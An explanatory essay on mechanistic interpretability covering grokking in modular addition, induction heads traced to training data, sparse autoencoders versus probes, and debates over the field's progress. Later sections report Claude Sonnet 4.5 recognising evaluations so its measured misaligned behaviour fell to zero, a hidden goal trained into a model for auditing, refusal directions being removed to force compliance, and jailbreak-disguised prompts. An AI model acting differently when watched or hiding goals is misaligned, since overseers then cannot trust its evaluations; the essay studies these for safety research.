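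About half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in Pythia-70M, a model five times as large. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a match with a circuit identified by interventions, because autoencoders can find readable features even in random networks. The clusters show which tokens the model treats alike, but not what it does with them.

Computing power is a serious obstacle to patterning, but less of one to measuring susceptibilities. Baker and colleagues spent about $5,000 to measure all 384 heads of a model with 1.4 billion parameters at a single checkpoint. The induction experiment, however, needed susceptibilities for a large share of the training data, which took about 500 times as much computation as training the small model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall as models grow, because training computation grows faster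 than the computation needed to measure a fixed number of components. They also suggest training a second model to predict the susceptibilities. Neither idea has been tested at scale, and Baker and colleagues warn that larger models will probably need more complex analysis than principal components.

### Explanation and control

A training recipe found by trial and error can control which structure forms without explaining why. Patterning also predicts which examples should affect that structure and in which direction, and retraining can show whether the prediction is wrong.

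The induction circuit formed because training rewarded the model for predicting repeated sequences, and it mostly didn't form without that reward. The experiment doesn't explain why the model predicts these sequences with heads in two layers working together, or why particular heads become induction heads. Induction heads are in different positions in models trained from different seeds, so the data alone can't determine which heads they will be.

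The bracket experiment comes closer to explaining why training produced one algorithm and not another. Changing the mix of examples changed how often each rule appeared, with the task and the type of network held fixed. But the researchers identified the rules from the models' answers, not their circuits. Two models that count brackets may do it in different ways, and the experiment can't explain why training produced one way over another.

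## Two circuits whose origins have been studied

Researchers have worked out how two circuits function and have studied how training produced them. One adds numbers modulo a prime in a small transformer. The other, the induction circuit, copies repeated sequences in language models.

### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. The model learned to place numbers on circles and add their angles, much as Llama does when it counts months.

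A sum modulo 5 shows the method. If each unit is 72 degrees, 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, and a standard identity gives the cosine of the sum:

cos(216° + 288°) = cos 216° cos 288° − sin 216° sin 288° = −0.25 − 0.56 = −0.81

A similar identity gives the sine, 0.59. Together they put the sum at 144 degrees, which is the position of 2, the correct answer. The network then gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(72° × (3 + 4 − c)), which is highest when c is correct. It can do the same on a second circle, where each unit is 144 degrees, and add the scores:

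| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with 72° per unit | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score with 144° per unit | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

On the first circle, 1 and 3 score fairly close to the correct answer, 2. They score lowest on the second circle, so adding the scores from both circles separates 2 clearly from everything else.

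The frequency of a circle is the number of times the numbers go round it. The two circles here have frequencies 1 and 2. With a modulus of 113, a single frequency would give the correct answer a score only 0.0015 higher than the best wrong answer. The trained transformer used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 2.59.

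Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in the model's logits. A single frequency explained at least 85 per cent of the variance of each of 433 of the 512 neurons in the feed-forward block. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent. The parts of the output that the account leaves out therefore seem to be mostly noise.

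### Tracking the circuit before accuracy rises

The transformer soon answered every training sum correctly, but its accuracy on sums outside the training set stayed low for thousands of epochs, then rose to nearly 100 per cent after about 10,000. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. If we look only at test accuracy, the network seems to learn nothing for a long time and then learn the rule suddenly.

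Knowing the circuit allowed Nanda and colleagues to look for its parts at earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before a sudden change in behaviour:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the logits. It falls as the circuit starts to work.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training sums when those five frequencies are missing. Memorised answers draw on all frequencies, so losing five barely affects them. The excluded loss rises when the model starts to rely on the circuit instead.

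These measures divided the run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fell |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while training and test loss stayed flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss dropped suddenly and the weights shrank sharply |

The circuit therefore formed over about 8,000 epochs in which test loss barely changed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised solution, which interferes with the general algorithm, so test performance improves only when training removes that noise.

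The circuit doesn't explain why the model stopped relying on memorised answers, so Nanda and colleagues varied the training. With less weight decay, the model took much longer to generalise, and with no regularisation it never did. With enough training data, the delay disappeared. They conclude that weight decay favours the trigonometric circuit because the circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs. The progress measures show that the total squared weight was also falling during circuit formation, so weight decay was probably already favouring the circuit then.

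The five key frequencies come from the finished model, so nobody could have calculated either loss during training. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the sudden change will come. Biderman and colleagues want theories that predict properties of a model before training ends, and by that standard this is still an explanation after the fact.

Progress measures also depend on finding suitable coordinates. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that the number of important frequencies tracks progress well for modular addition but not for multiplication, where a different measure works better. Networks trained to multiply seemed to use nearly all frequencies, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to analysing multiplication with waves suited to addition.

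Modulo 5, for example, every nonzero number is a power of 2: 1 is 2⁰, 2 is 2¹, 4 is 2² and 3 is 2³. To multiply 3 by 4, one can add the exponents 3 and 2 to get 5. The powers repeat every four steps, so 2⁵ equals 2¹, and the answer is 2. When the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent, the embedding used only a few frequencies and the neurons fell into clear groups. The network was still adding on a circle, but with the numbers ordered by exponent.

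### Why the features are waves

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) construct a network that gets every sum right without relying on a few waves, and ask why training doesn't produce it. They explain this using the margin, which is the smallest gap across all examples between the correct logit and the highest wrong one, for weights of a fixed total size. By an earlier theorem, when the penalty on large weights is very small, the weights with the lowest penalised loss have nearly the largest possible margin.

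They studied a network with one hidden layer, in which each neuron adds

(u_a + v_b)² w_c

to the logit for answer c when the inputs are a and b. Here u, v and w are lists of weights with one entry per number. The square contains the product 2u_a v_b, which supplies the multiplication that the trigonometric identities need. Morwani and colleagues prove that in any network with the largest margin, each active neuron's three lists are waves of one shared frequency. The network as a whole must use every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2, where p is the modulus.

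Each neuron specialises in one frequency because the total of its squared amplitudes is fixed, and it contributes more to the margin on average when that total isn't split between frequencies. This average contribution is proportional to a sum with one term per frequency, the product of that frequency's amplitudes in u, v and w. If we treat each wave as having a single amplitude and set the total to 1, putting everything into one frequency makes each amplitude 0.58, and their product is 0.19. Dividing the total equally between two frequencies makes each amplitude 0.41, and the two products add up to only 0.14.

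The network needs many frequencies for a different reason. Dividing the same total weight among more circles can widen the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer. In the table for modulo 5, the lead is 0.69 with one circle. If the network divides the weight equally between the two circles, each contributes half its score, and the lead becomes (2 + 0.5)/2, or 1.25.

The theorem's second requirement is that the phases, or offsets, of the waves u and v add up to the phase of w. Multiplying the three waves produces a useful term, cos(k(a + b − c)), where k is the frequency converted to an angle, and several unwanted terms. The requirement makes the useful term the same whatever the individual phases are, so neurons with different phases can reinforce it while cancelling the unwanted terms.

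When Morwani and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent, the networks approached the predicted margin, and almost all of each neuron's input weights lay in a single frequency. The proof doesn't cover a network with ReLU neurons and an ordinary weight penalty, but there the strongest frequency still accounted for about 90 per cent. Morwani and colleagues also proved a similar result for some other operations, including combining permutations of up to five objects, where irreducible representations take the place of waves.

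Morwani and colleagues give a strong answer to why the network uses waves, because they derived the features from the task, the form of the network and the penalty, without looking at trained weights. But they made assumptions that don't hold for the transformer. Their training data contain every possible sum, so the theorem can't explain why a model memorises before it generalises. They also characterise the best weights but don't prove that gradient descent finds them.

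The transformer also used only five frequencies, whereas the theorem predicts all 56 for a modulus of 113. The form of the penalty on weights may partly explain the difference. Morwani and colleagues add up the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, so a fixed total can be divided among neurons without reducing the output. The usual penalty adds up squared weights instead. In their quadratic network, dividing a fixed sum of squares equally between two neurons would reduce the combined output by 29 per cent, so the usual penalty favours using fewer neurons. It may have a similar effect in the transformer, which multiplies several layers of weights together, but nobody has proved this.

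*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) analyses how training proceeds in another two-layer quadratic network on modular addition, and predicts that the network acquires its frequencies in steps. Training slows near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions, and then leaves it as a new frequency emerges. In the paper's example with a modulus of 20, however, each number is encoded as a shifted copy of a pattern made from three waves of unequal strength, so some of the structure is already in the inputs. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) also analyses a simplified network, and says that it remains difficult to explain theoretically how transformers do modular addition.

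### Why those five frequencies

The task itself can't explain why the transformer uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If every number is relabeled by doubling it modulo 113, the addition table remains valid, because a + b = c implies 2a + 2b = 2c. But a wave with frequency 14 in the new labels has frequency 28 in the old ones. Since 113 is prime, multiplying by other numbers can turn any of the 56 frequencies into any other, so all 56 are equivalent in the full table. Which ones the transformer uses must depend on something that breaks this symmetry, such as the random initial weights or the particular sums in the training set.

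The question of where this circuit came from therefore has several parts, with different answers. Nanda and colleagues identified the waves, which made it possible to track them. Their experiments with weight decay explain why the model stopped relying on memorised answers. The margin theorem explains why waves are a good solution in a related network, and the symmetry argument shows that the task does not determine which frequencies the model uses.

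Morwani and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zhong and colleagues, which found that networks can do modular addition with other algorithms that also rely on waves. Someone who predicted the features correctly could therefore still be wrong about how the network combines them.

### Copying with two heads

Suppose a text contains the tokens "kiwi lamp door kiwi". An induction circuit predicts that "lamp" comes next, in two steps:

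1. At "lamp", a previous-token head attends one position back and adds information about "kiwi" to the residual stream.
2. At the second "kiwi", an induction head in a later layer looks for a position whose previous token was "kiwi". It finds "lamp", attends to it, and raises the logit for "lamp".

The induction head's query-key form matches the current token with stored information about a previous token. Its output-value map then converts the attended token into a prediction. This mechanism works for any pair of tokens, even a pair that never appeared together in training, so researchers can test it on random sequences.

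The architecture explains part of this design. In a transformer with one layer, the key at "lamp" can depend only on that token and its position, so no head could find "lamp" by looking for what came before it. A head can do that only after another component has moved the information about "kiwi" to "lamp". But the architecture also allows a different circuit, in which a first head finds the position of the earlier "kiwi" and a second attends to the position after it.

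In 2022, Olsson and colleagues reported that induction heads form abruptly early in training. Biderman and colleagues recount that models became better at using context at the same time. One possible reason for the abruptness is that the induction head can't match tokens in this way until the previous-token head supplies the information.

### Tracing one head to its training data

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tried to find the training examples that cause an induction head to form. They retrained four Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters from scratch, using the original settings, so that they could save checkpoints more often. They selected one induction head in each model to study.

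They adapted influence functions by replacing the usual test loss with a measure of the head's function. They gave the model sequences in which a block of random tokens repeats, and measured how much the head's output directly raised the logit of the correct next token. They then estimated each training sample's influence on that measure, counting only changes to the head's own weights.

For the smallest model, they scored all of the roughly one million samples it was trained on between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when the head formed. They selected the 100,000 highest-scoring samples, just under 10 per cent, and trained the model again in two ways. In one, they ignored the gradients from those samples, which amounts to deleting them. In the other, they inserted extra copies of the samples shortly before the head normally forms. As controls, they deleted or duplicated the same number of random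 samples.

In all four models, deleting the selected samples weakened or delayed the head, and duplicating them made it form sooner. Deleting or duplicating random samples had little effect. The researchers mainly tracked the head by its attention pattern, but in the smallest model they also removed it and measured the effect on the correct logit, and the two measurements agreed. Similar experiments worked for previous-token heads.

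The retraining result is better evidence than the scores alone, because it could have contradicted them. It also suggests that influence functions can help study a simple circuit as it forms, although Grosse and colleagues had expected them to miss the formation of complex ones. However, the comparison shows only that the top tenth of samples matters more than a random tenth, not that each sample's estimated influence is accurate.

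The method also leaves out indirect effects. A sample could help the induction head by strengthening the previous-token head, but this wouldn't show up in a score based only on the induction head's weights. Chen and colleagues restricted the method this way because following every path through the network would make it hard to tell which head a sample had affected.

### Repetitive text

Many of the highest-scoring samples were highly repetitive, including XML files with blocks of encoded data, LaTeX documents, computer code, database records, and a meaningless string that repeated "Aczg". This makes sense because induction heads exploit repetition. It also means that text a developer might discard as noise can help a useful circuit form.

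Chen and colleagues tested this by generating new repetitive text. They gave the 2,000 highest-scoring samples from the smallest model to DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, which extracted about 900 patterns and wrote programs to produce more text like them. Adding this text during training increased the head's score in every model:

| Model size | Score with normal training | Score with added text |
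|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31 million | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70 million | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160 million | 0.508 | 0.558 |

These scores are from the end of the period in which the head forms, so they measure how fast it develops, not necessarily how strong it is in the finished model. Patterns from the smallest model helped the largest model more than its own patterns, which raised its score only to 0.521. In tests on the smallest model, small amounts of generated text worked better than the same amounts of real high-scoring samples, but real samples worked better when the researchers added 100,000. The researchers suggest that the generated text had too little variety.

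Repeated phrases don't explain the whole effect. In a control, the researchers added text that had the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens as the selected samples and matched them in subject area and other properties, but it helped less. Choosing samples by their effect on the head's attention, without considering what the head copies, also worked less well. The influence scores therefore captured something beyond simple repetition, but the experiments don't identify it.

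For two larger models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the researchers only calculated scores and read the highest-scoring samples, which included repeated templates and tables as well as exact repetition. They didn't retrain these models, so it isn't known whether those samples affect the models' heads.

### Timing and formation

The models eventually reached similar induction scores whether Chen and colleagues deleted or duplicated the selected samples, so the samples had more effect on when the head formed than on whether it formed. Chen and colleagues describe the deletion results as confirming that the samples are necessary for the circuit to develop, which is too strong because the head developed without them.

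Other experiments support this conclusion. In the smallest model, the head's score still rose noticeably when the researchers ignored 95 per cent of the samples in the formation period. The influential samples were also spread evenly through training. When the researchers replaced those from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential samples from earlier or later, the replacements still worked better than random ones. The head's abrupt appearance therefore doesn't come from a sudden supply of influential samples.

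Chen and colleagues conclude that the effect of training builds up steadily until the head forms, and that influential samples make it form sooner. The sudden growth could come from parts of the circuit reinforcing each other, as the two weights did in the earlier w₁w₂ example, but these experiments didn't test that.

Wang and Murfet prevented most induction heads from forming by removing the tokens most strongly associated with induction throughout training. Chen and colleagues removed at most a tenth of the samples, which left plenty of repetition in the rest, so the two results need not conflict. Like the circle of months, the induction circuit seems to depend on a pattern found in much of the training data.

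The data also seem to promote the induction mechanism more than any particular head. In the smallest model, the samples selected for one induction head scored about ten times as high for other induction heads as for most unrelated heads, and adding or deleting these samples affected the other induction heads too. In the largest model, similar interventions weakened some heads and strengthened others, as if one head had replaced another.

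The researchers could write a probe for the head only because they knew from the circuit that it should copy the token after an earlier match. They used gradients to link the head to repetitive text, and retraining gave evidence that this text affects when the head forms.

### Whether induction heads cause in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. Chen and colleagues measured it with a score that Olsson and colleagues proposed, the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the first 50. For example, losses of 3.0 and 4.2 give a score of −1.2. A more negative score means the model benefits more from the earlier text. Deleting the selected samples made in-context learning worse, and duplicating them improved it. Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence that induction heads contribute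 to in-context learning.

But the experiment changed the training data as well as the heads. Repetitive text might also train other components to use context, so the score could improve even if the induction heads contributed nothing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such hidden causes are possible. One could test for them by adding the repetitive text while preventing induction heads from forming, then checking whether in-context learning still improves.

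In a 2025 study, Crosbie and Shutova removed induction heads from trained models and found that the models became worse at learning from a few examples. This method avoids the problem with the training data, though removing a head can also disrupt computations that don't depend on its usual role. Together, the two kinds of experiment make it likely that induction heads contribute to in-context learning.

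How much induction heads contribute seems to change during training. Biderman and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Singh and colleagues in which in-context learning could be limited to an early stage. They also cite Yin and Steinhardt (2025) for the finding that language models rely less on induction heads to perform a task as they memorise it in their weights. Chen and colleagues ran their retraining experiments on small models early in training, so their results can't establish how important induction heads are in a large, fully trained model.

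The score also covers more than one ability. A model can predict later tokens better by copying a name, recognising the topic, or working out a rule from examples. Induction heads clearly help with copying, but the basic circuit isn't enough for many tasks that require a rule. In the prompt "happy: positive, awful: negative, lovely:", the first colon is followed by "positive" and the second by "negative". Copying what followed an earlier colon would narrow the answer to these two labels, but choosing between them requires some knowledge of what "lovely" means.

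## Whether the research programme is progressing

Researchers knew that networks add numbers by representing them on circles before they had a theory of why, and they found induction heads before anyone traced one to its training data. Explanations that come after a discovery may be correct, but a field can produce them whether or not it is making progress. Around 1970, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a test for progress. A research programme progresses if changes to its assumptions lead to new predictions, some of which turn out to be true, and degenerates if the changes only explain away failures.

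Astronomy has an example of each outcome. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the orbit predicted by Newton's theory, and astronomers kept the theory by assuming an unseen planet. They calculated where to look for it, and observers found Neptune. Astronomers later tried to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit by assuming another unseen planet, but nobody found one.

Lakatos also separated the core assumptions that researchers protect from those they are willing to change. In mechanistic interpretability, the core assumption is that trained networks contain algorithms people can understand. Researchers have changed the units they study, from neurons to directions to curved shapes. Applying Lakatos's test to these changes and choosing the predictions are both the author's own interpretation.

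### Neurons, directions and curves

One risky prediction is that a neuron that seems to detect a concept in one collection of text will detect it in others. Some of BERT's neurons failed this test. Superposition could explain the failure, since a neuron may respond to a mixture of features. But the same explanation could fit almost any confusing neuron, so it would not count as progress on its own.

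Studying directions instead of neurons has produced new predictions. For example, if a single direction controls whether a chat model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. It did, and Barez and colleagues list the control of refusals among the field's practical results. This result supports the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, but not the stronger hope that a sparse dictionary would recover a model's own concepts.

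The co-occurrence theory predicted the fine waves on the sphere of stars before anyone had looked for them, and most of the models tested had them. The circle of months doesn't count as a new prediction, because researchers had found it in language models before the theory explained it. The obvious guess about how a model would use this circle was wrong for Llama, which adds ordinary numbers instead. By Lakatos's test, the study of geometry is progressing in its account of what representations look like, but its account of how models compute with them has a more mixed record.

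The three kinds of unit also haven't replaced one another in order. Neuron circuits matched dictionary circuits in Llama once researchers had a better way of choosing the neurons, so neurons had failed earlier partly because of how researchers chose them.

### A failed prediction about sparse features

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), then announced in March 2025 that it was giving them lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team described an experiment that contributed to the decision. They reasoned that if SAE features match the concepts a model uses, a classifier limited to a few features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data. It should therefore work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary linear probe, which can use every dimension of the activations.

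The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts given to Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The roughly 4,000 training prompts included harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks, wordings designed to get round a model's refusals. They also included harmful-looking text in a harmless setting, such as a question about how many words the text contained. The researchers tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new harmless settings.

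Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. One SAE feature wasn't enough for a probe to fit the training data. With about 20 features, a probe fit that data and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Ordinary probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

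The SAE features did help the team notice that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could detect such problems about as well.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disagreed about what the experiment had refuted. The prediction assumes that SAE features match the model's concepts and that classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts. Marks argued that the second assumption could be false even if an SAE decomposed the activations perfectly. Marks also does not count a linear probe used only as a classifier as an interpretability method. On that view, the result should lower expectations for interpretability in general, not only for SAEs.

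A member of the DeepMind team replied that the team had based its decision on several failures, including attempts to make models unlearn information, and on how hard it had been to find tasks where SAEs beat simpler methods. This is a better argument than one based on the single experiment, because a defender of SAEs would need a different excuse for each failure. Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, and said it was hard to tell which of the SAEs' flaws could be fixed.

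### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

In late 2025, a Google DeepMind team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering and now judged its work by proxy tasks. These are measurable tasks on current models that should indicate progress towards a larger safety goal.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) takes its main example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent because it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Nanda stresses that this simple method worked better than more complex ones. The researchers didn't need a full account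 of how the model recognised tests, but they did have to consider whether the intervention had side effects that could themselves produce misaligned behaviour.

A proxy task can also test understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked other teams to find it. Google DeepMind proposes judging ambitious reverse-engineering by tasks like this, instead of by how accurately a dictionary reconstructs activations. It calls full reverse-engineering one bet among several and doesn't say the work should stop. It has doubts because learned dictionaries have persistent errors, later components can compensate for ablated ones, and current models take long sequences of actions.

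*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to using interpretability tools while judging success by a chosen downstream metric. Google DeepMind acknowledges a version of this problem. A lie detector that detects only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

Defenders of the ambitious aim argue that partial understanding can't rule out hidden failures. According to Barez and colleagues, they propose testing whether features and circuits are faithful to the model, leniently at first and more strictly as methods improve. This would at least give the field a record of progress, though a circuit can pass a lenient test and fail a strict one, as the six subcomponents for "The princess lost" did.

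Barez and colleagues compare these approaches with two that study training. In developmental interpretability, researchers try to explain how structure forms, often using singular learning theory. In interpretability across time, they aim to forecast and control what a training run will produce.

| Approach | Expected time to impact | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Short | High | Medium |
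| Ambitious | Long | Low | High |
| Developmental | Long | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Medium | Medium | Unknown |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The "high" rating for ambitious work presumably describes a complete understanding, which nobody has of a large model. Most results from ambitious work still come from small, controlled settings.

Barez and colleagues note that simply prompting a model often works better than changing its internals. They also describe an encouraging case for SAEs, PISCES, which removes a concept from a model's weights. It finds the SAE features for the concept, identifies which output vectors of the feed-forward blocks activate them, and rewrites those vectors with the features' coefficients made negative. This reduced accuracy on the targeted concepts to near chance and damaged other knowledge less than the comparison methods did. The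 failures that led DeepMind to change direction therefore don't show that dictionaries are useless for editing models.

### The case for top-down study

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott reject the ambitious aim more completely in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following individual molecules. They argue that a model whose weights take up terabytes probably has no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. If such an explanation existed, engineers could presumably have built a much simpler model. A short summary would also leave out the unusual cases in which systems are most likely to be dangerous.

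The argument about length is strong against a complete explanation of a model, but weaker against an explanation of one behaviour, such as subject-verb agreement in Llama, which needed only a tiny fraction of the neurons. The point about unusual cases applies to both kinds of explanation. In DeepMind's 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, researchers took months to find components involved in one task, and these components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

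Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns from interpretability as "roughly nonexistent". Their list of failures includes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter to a decision. These maps belong to the older work on individual decisions, so their failure is weak evidence about circuits. PISCES and the steering of Sonnet 4.5 are counterexamples to the claim of nonexistent returns, although the steering supports their view that useful control doesn't require knowing the mechanism.

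Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop, as an alternative. It treats patterns of activity across many neurons as its basic units and uses them to monitor or change a model's behaviour. This is closer to recent mechanistic work than the contrast between "top-down" and "bottom-up" suggests, because researchers who study directions and curves also look at patterns across many neurons. The main difference is that these researchers go on to ask how the weights produce and use those patterns.

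Goodfire thinks this further step is essential. It compares trying to understand a network's computation without its geometry to working out how a laptop sorts numbers without knowing what bits are. It calls the evidence for curved structure "abundant and undeniable", and expects a full understanding of representations and computations to reveal when a model will fail. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Its many examples show that curves are common, but not that models use all of them.

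Goodfire reports finding a previously unknown class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by studying a curve inside a model trained on epigenomic data (chemical marks that affect how genes are used). Checking whether these biomarkers help to identify the disease in new patients could be a more demanding test of the approach. If they do, studying the geometry will have led to a discovery about something other than neural networks.

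### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues want to explain training with mathematics, much as mechanics explains motion, and they call the proposed theory learning mechanics. It would start from the architecture, data, objective and update rule, and derive quantities that experiments can check. It would mostly describe averages and other summary statistics, as physics describes the pressure of a gas without following every molecule.

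One of its best results concerns the learning rate. Engineers can write it as

learning rate = η₀ × widthᶜ

where width is the size of the network's layers and the theory supplies the exponent c. If c is −1, for example, a rate of 0.01 at width 256 becomes 0.001 at width 2,560. With the right scaling of this and other settings, the best η₀ stays nearly constant as the network grows. Engineers can therefore find it on a small model and use it on a large one, where trial and error would be much more expensive. The theory behind this describes infinitely wide networks, so it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical sizes.

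For interpretability, Simon and colleagues propose to turn four working assumptions into precise claims:

- **Linear representability:** this is the linear representation hypothesis.
- **Locality:** features and circuits occupy identifiable subsets of a model's components.
- **Sparsity:** each feature or circuit matters on only a small fraction of inputs.
- **Compositionality:** complex computations are built from simpler, modular ones.

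A theory would derive each assumption from the data and training process, and specify when that assumption fails. The work on co-occurrence has begun to do this for the first assumption, by explaining why linear probes can recover dates from representations that lie on a curve. Simon and colleagues still list the definition of a feature as an open problem. This is a serious gap because the other assumptions also refer to features.

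Simon and colleagues also answer sceptics who point out that decades of work have produced no theory. They reply that large networks are recent and unusually easy to measure, and that other sciences took decades to mature. They admit that a theory of language models is far off, but expect partial theories to be useful before then, as with learning rates. Others say that we need a theory of data. Simon and colleagues agree, but say we also need a theory of how networks learn from data. Some expect AI systems to work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think human experts will remain involved for some time, and that people will need a theory they can understand to oversee AI.

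These answers show that the project is reasonable, but not that it will succeed. Its clearest successes concern loss, learning rates and simplified networks. No theory can yet predict from first principles how quickly a large model's loss falls as the model grows, though researchers have measured this many times.

Simon and colleagues say they want learning mechanics to support mechanistic interpretability, not replace it. So far, interpretability researchers have found structures such as induction heads and the waves used in modular addition, and theorists have then tried to explain why training produces them. Learning mechanics is also too coarse to determine what a feature means, or which 28 of Llama's neurons add months.

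The two programmes nevertheless have different core assumptions. Learning mechanics assumes that training follows simple mathematical laws, while mechanistic interpretability assumes that the trained network contains algorithms people can understand. If training followed such laws but most of the resulting algorithms were incomprehensible, learning mechanics would remain viable and could replace much of the ambitious mechanistic interpretability programme. If its laws instead predict which understandable mechanisms will form, learning mechanics will have extended that programme.

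### What auditing and steering require

The researchers who steered Sonnet 4.5 didn't need to know why training had taught it to recognise tests. To remove a known flaw from one finished model, it is often enough to find a direction that corrects it and check for side effects.

Auditors can sometimes use the training data without needing a theory of training. Marks reports that in the experiment with the hidden goal, searching the data by meaning was a good alternative to methods that look inside the model. Marks expects interpretability to be most useful when people lack data that would separate a good mechanism from a bad one. For example, when the user is right, a model that gives the correct answer behaves the same as one that says what its user believes.

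Training matters more when someone wants a change to last. Barez and colleagues describe evidence that safety training often suppresses abilities without removing them, so later training on unrelated tasks can bring them back. In contrast, when researchers removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, the models were resistant to relearning the corresponding ability through 10,000 steps of further training on such text. Filtering data requires a causal claim about which data produce an ability, but not knowledge of which circuit would have formed.

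Google DeepMind treats Sonnet 4.5 as a stand-in for more capable future models. But its successors may have no counterpart to a direction that suppresses test recognition in Sonnet 4.5, or may recognise tests in several ways at once. Researchers can repeat the experiment on each new model, but to know beforehand whether this method will still work, they would have to know why training leads a model to represent test recognition along a single direction.
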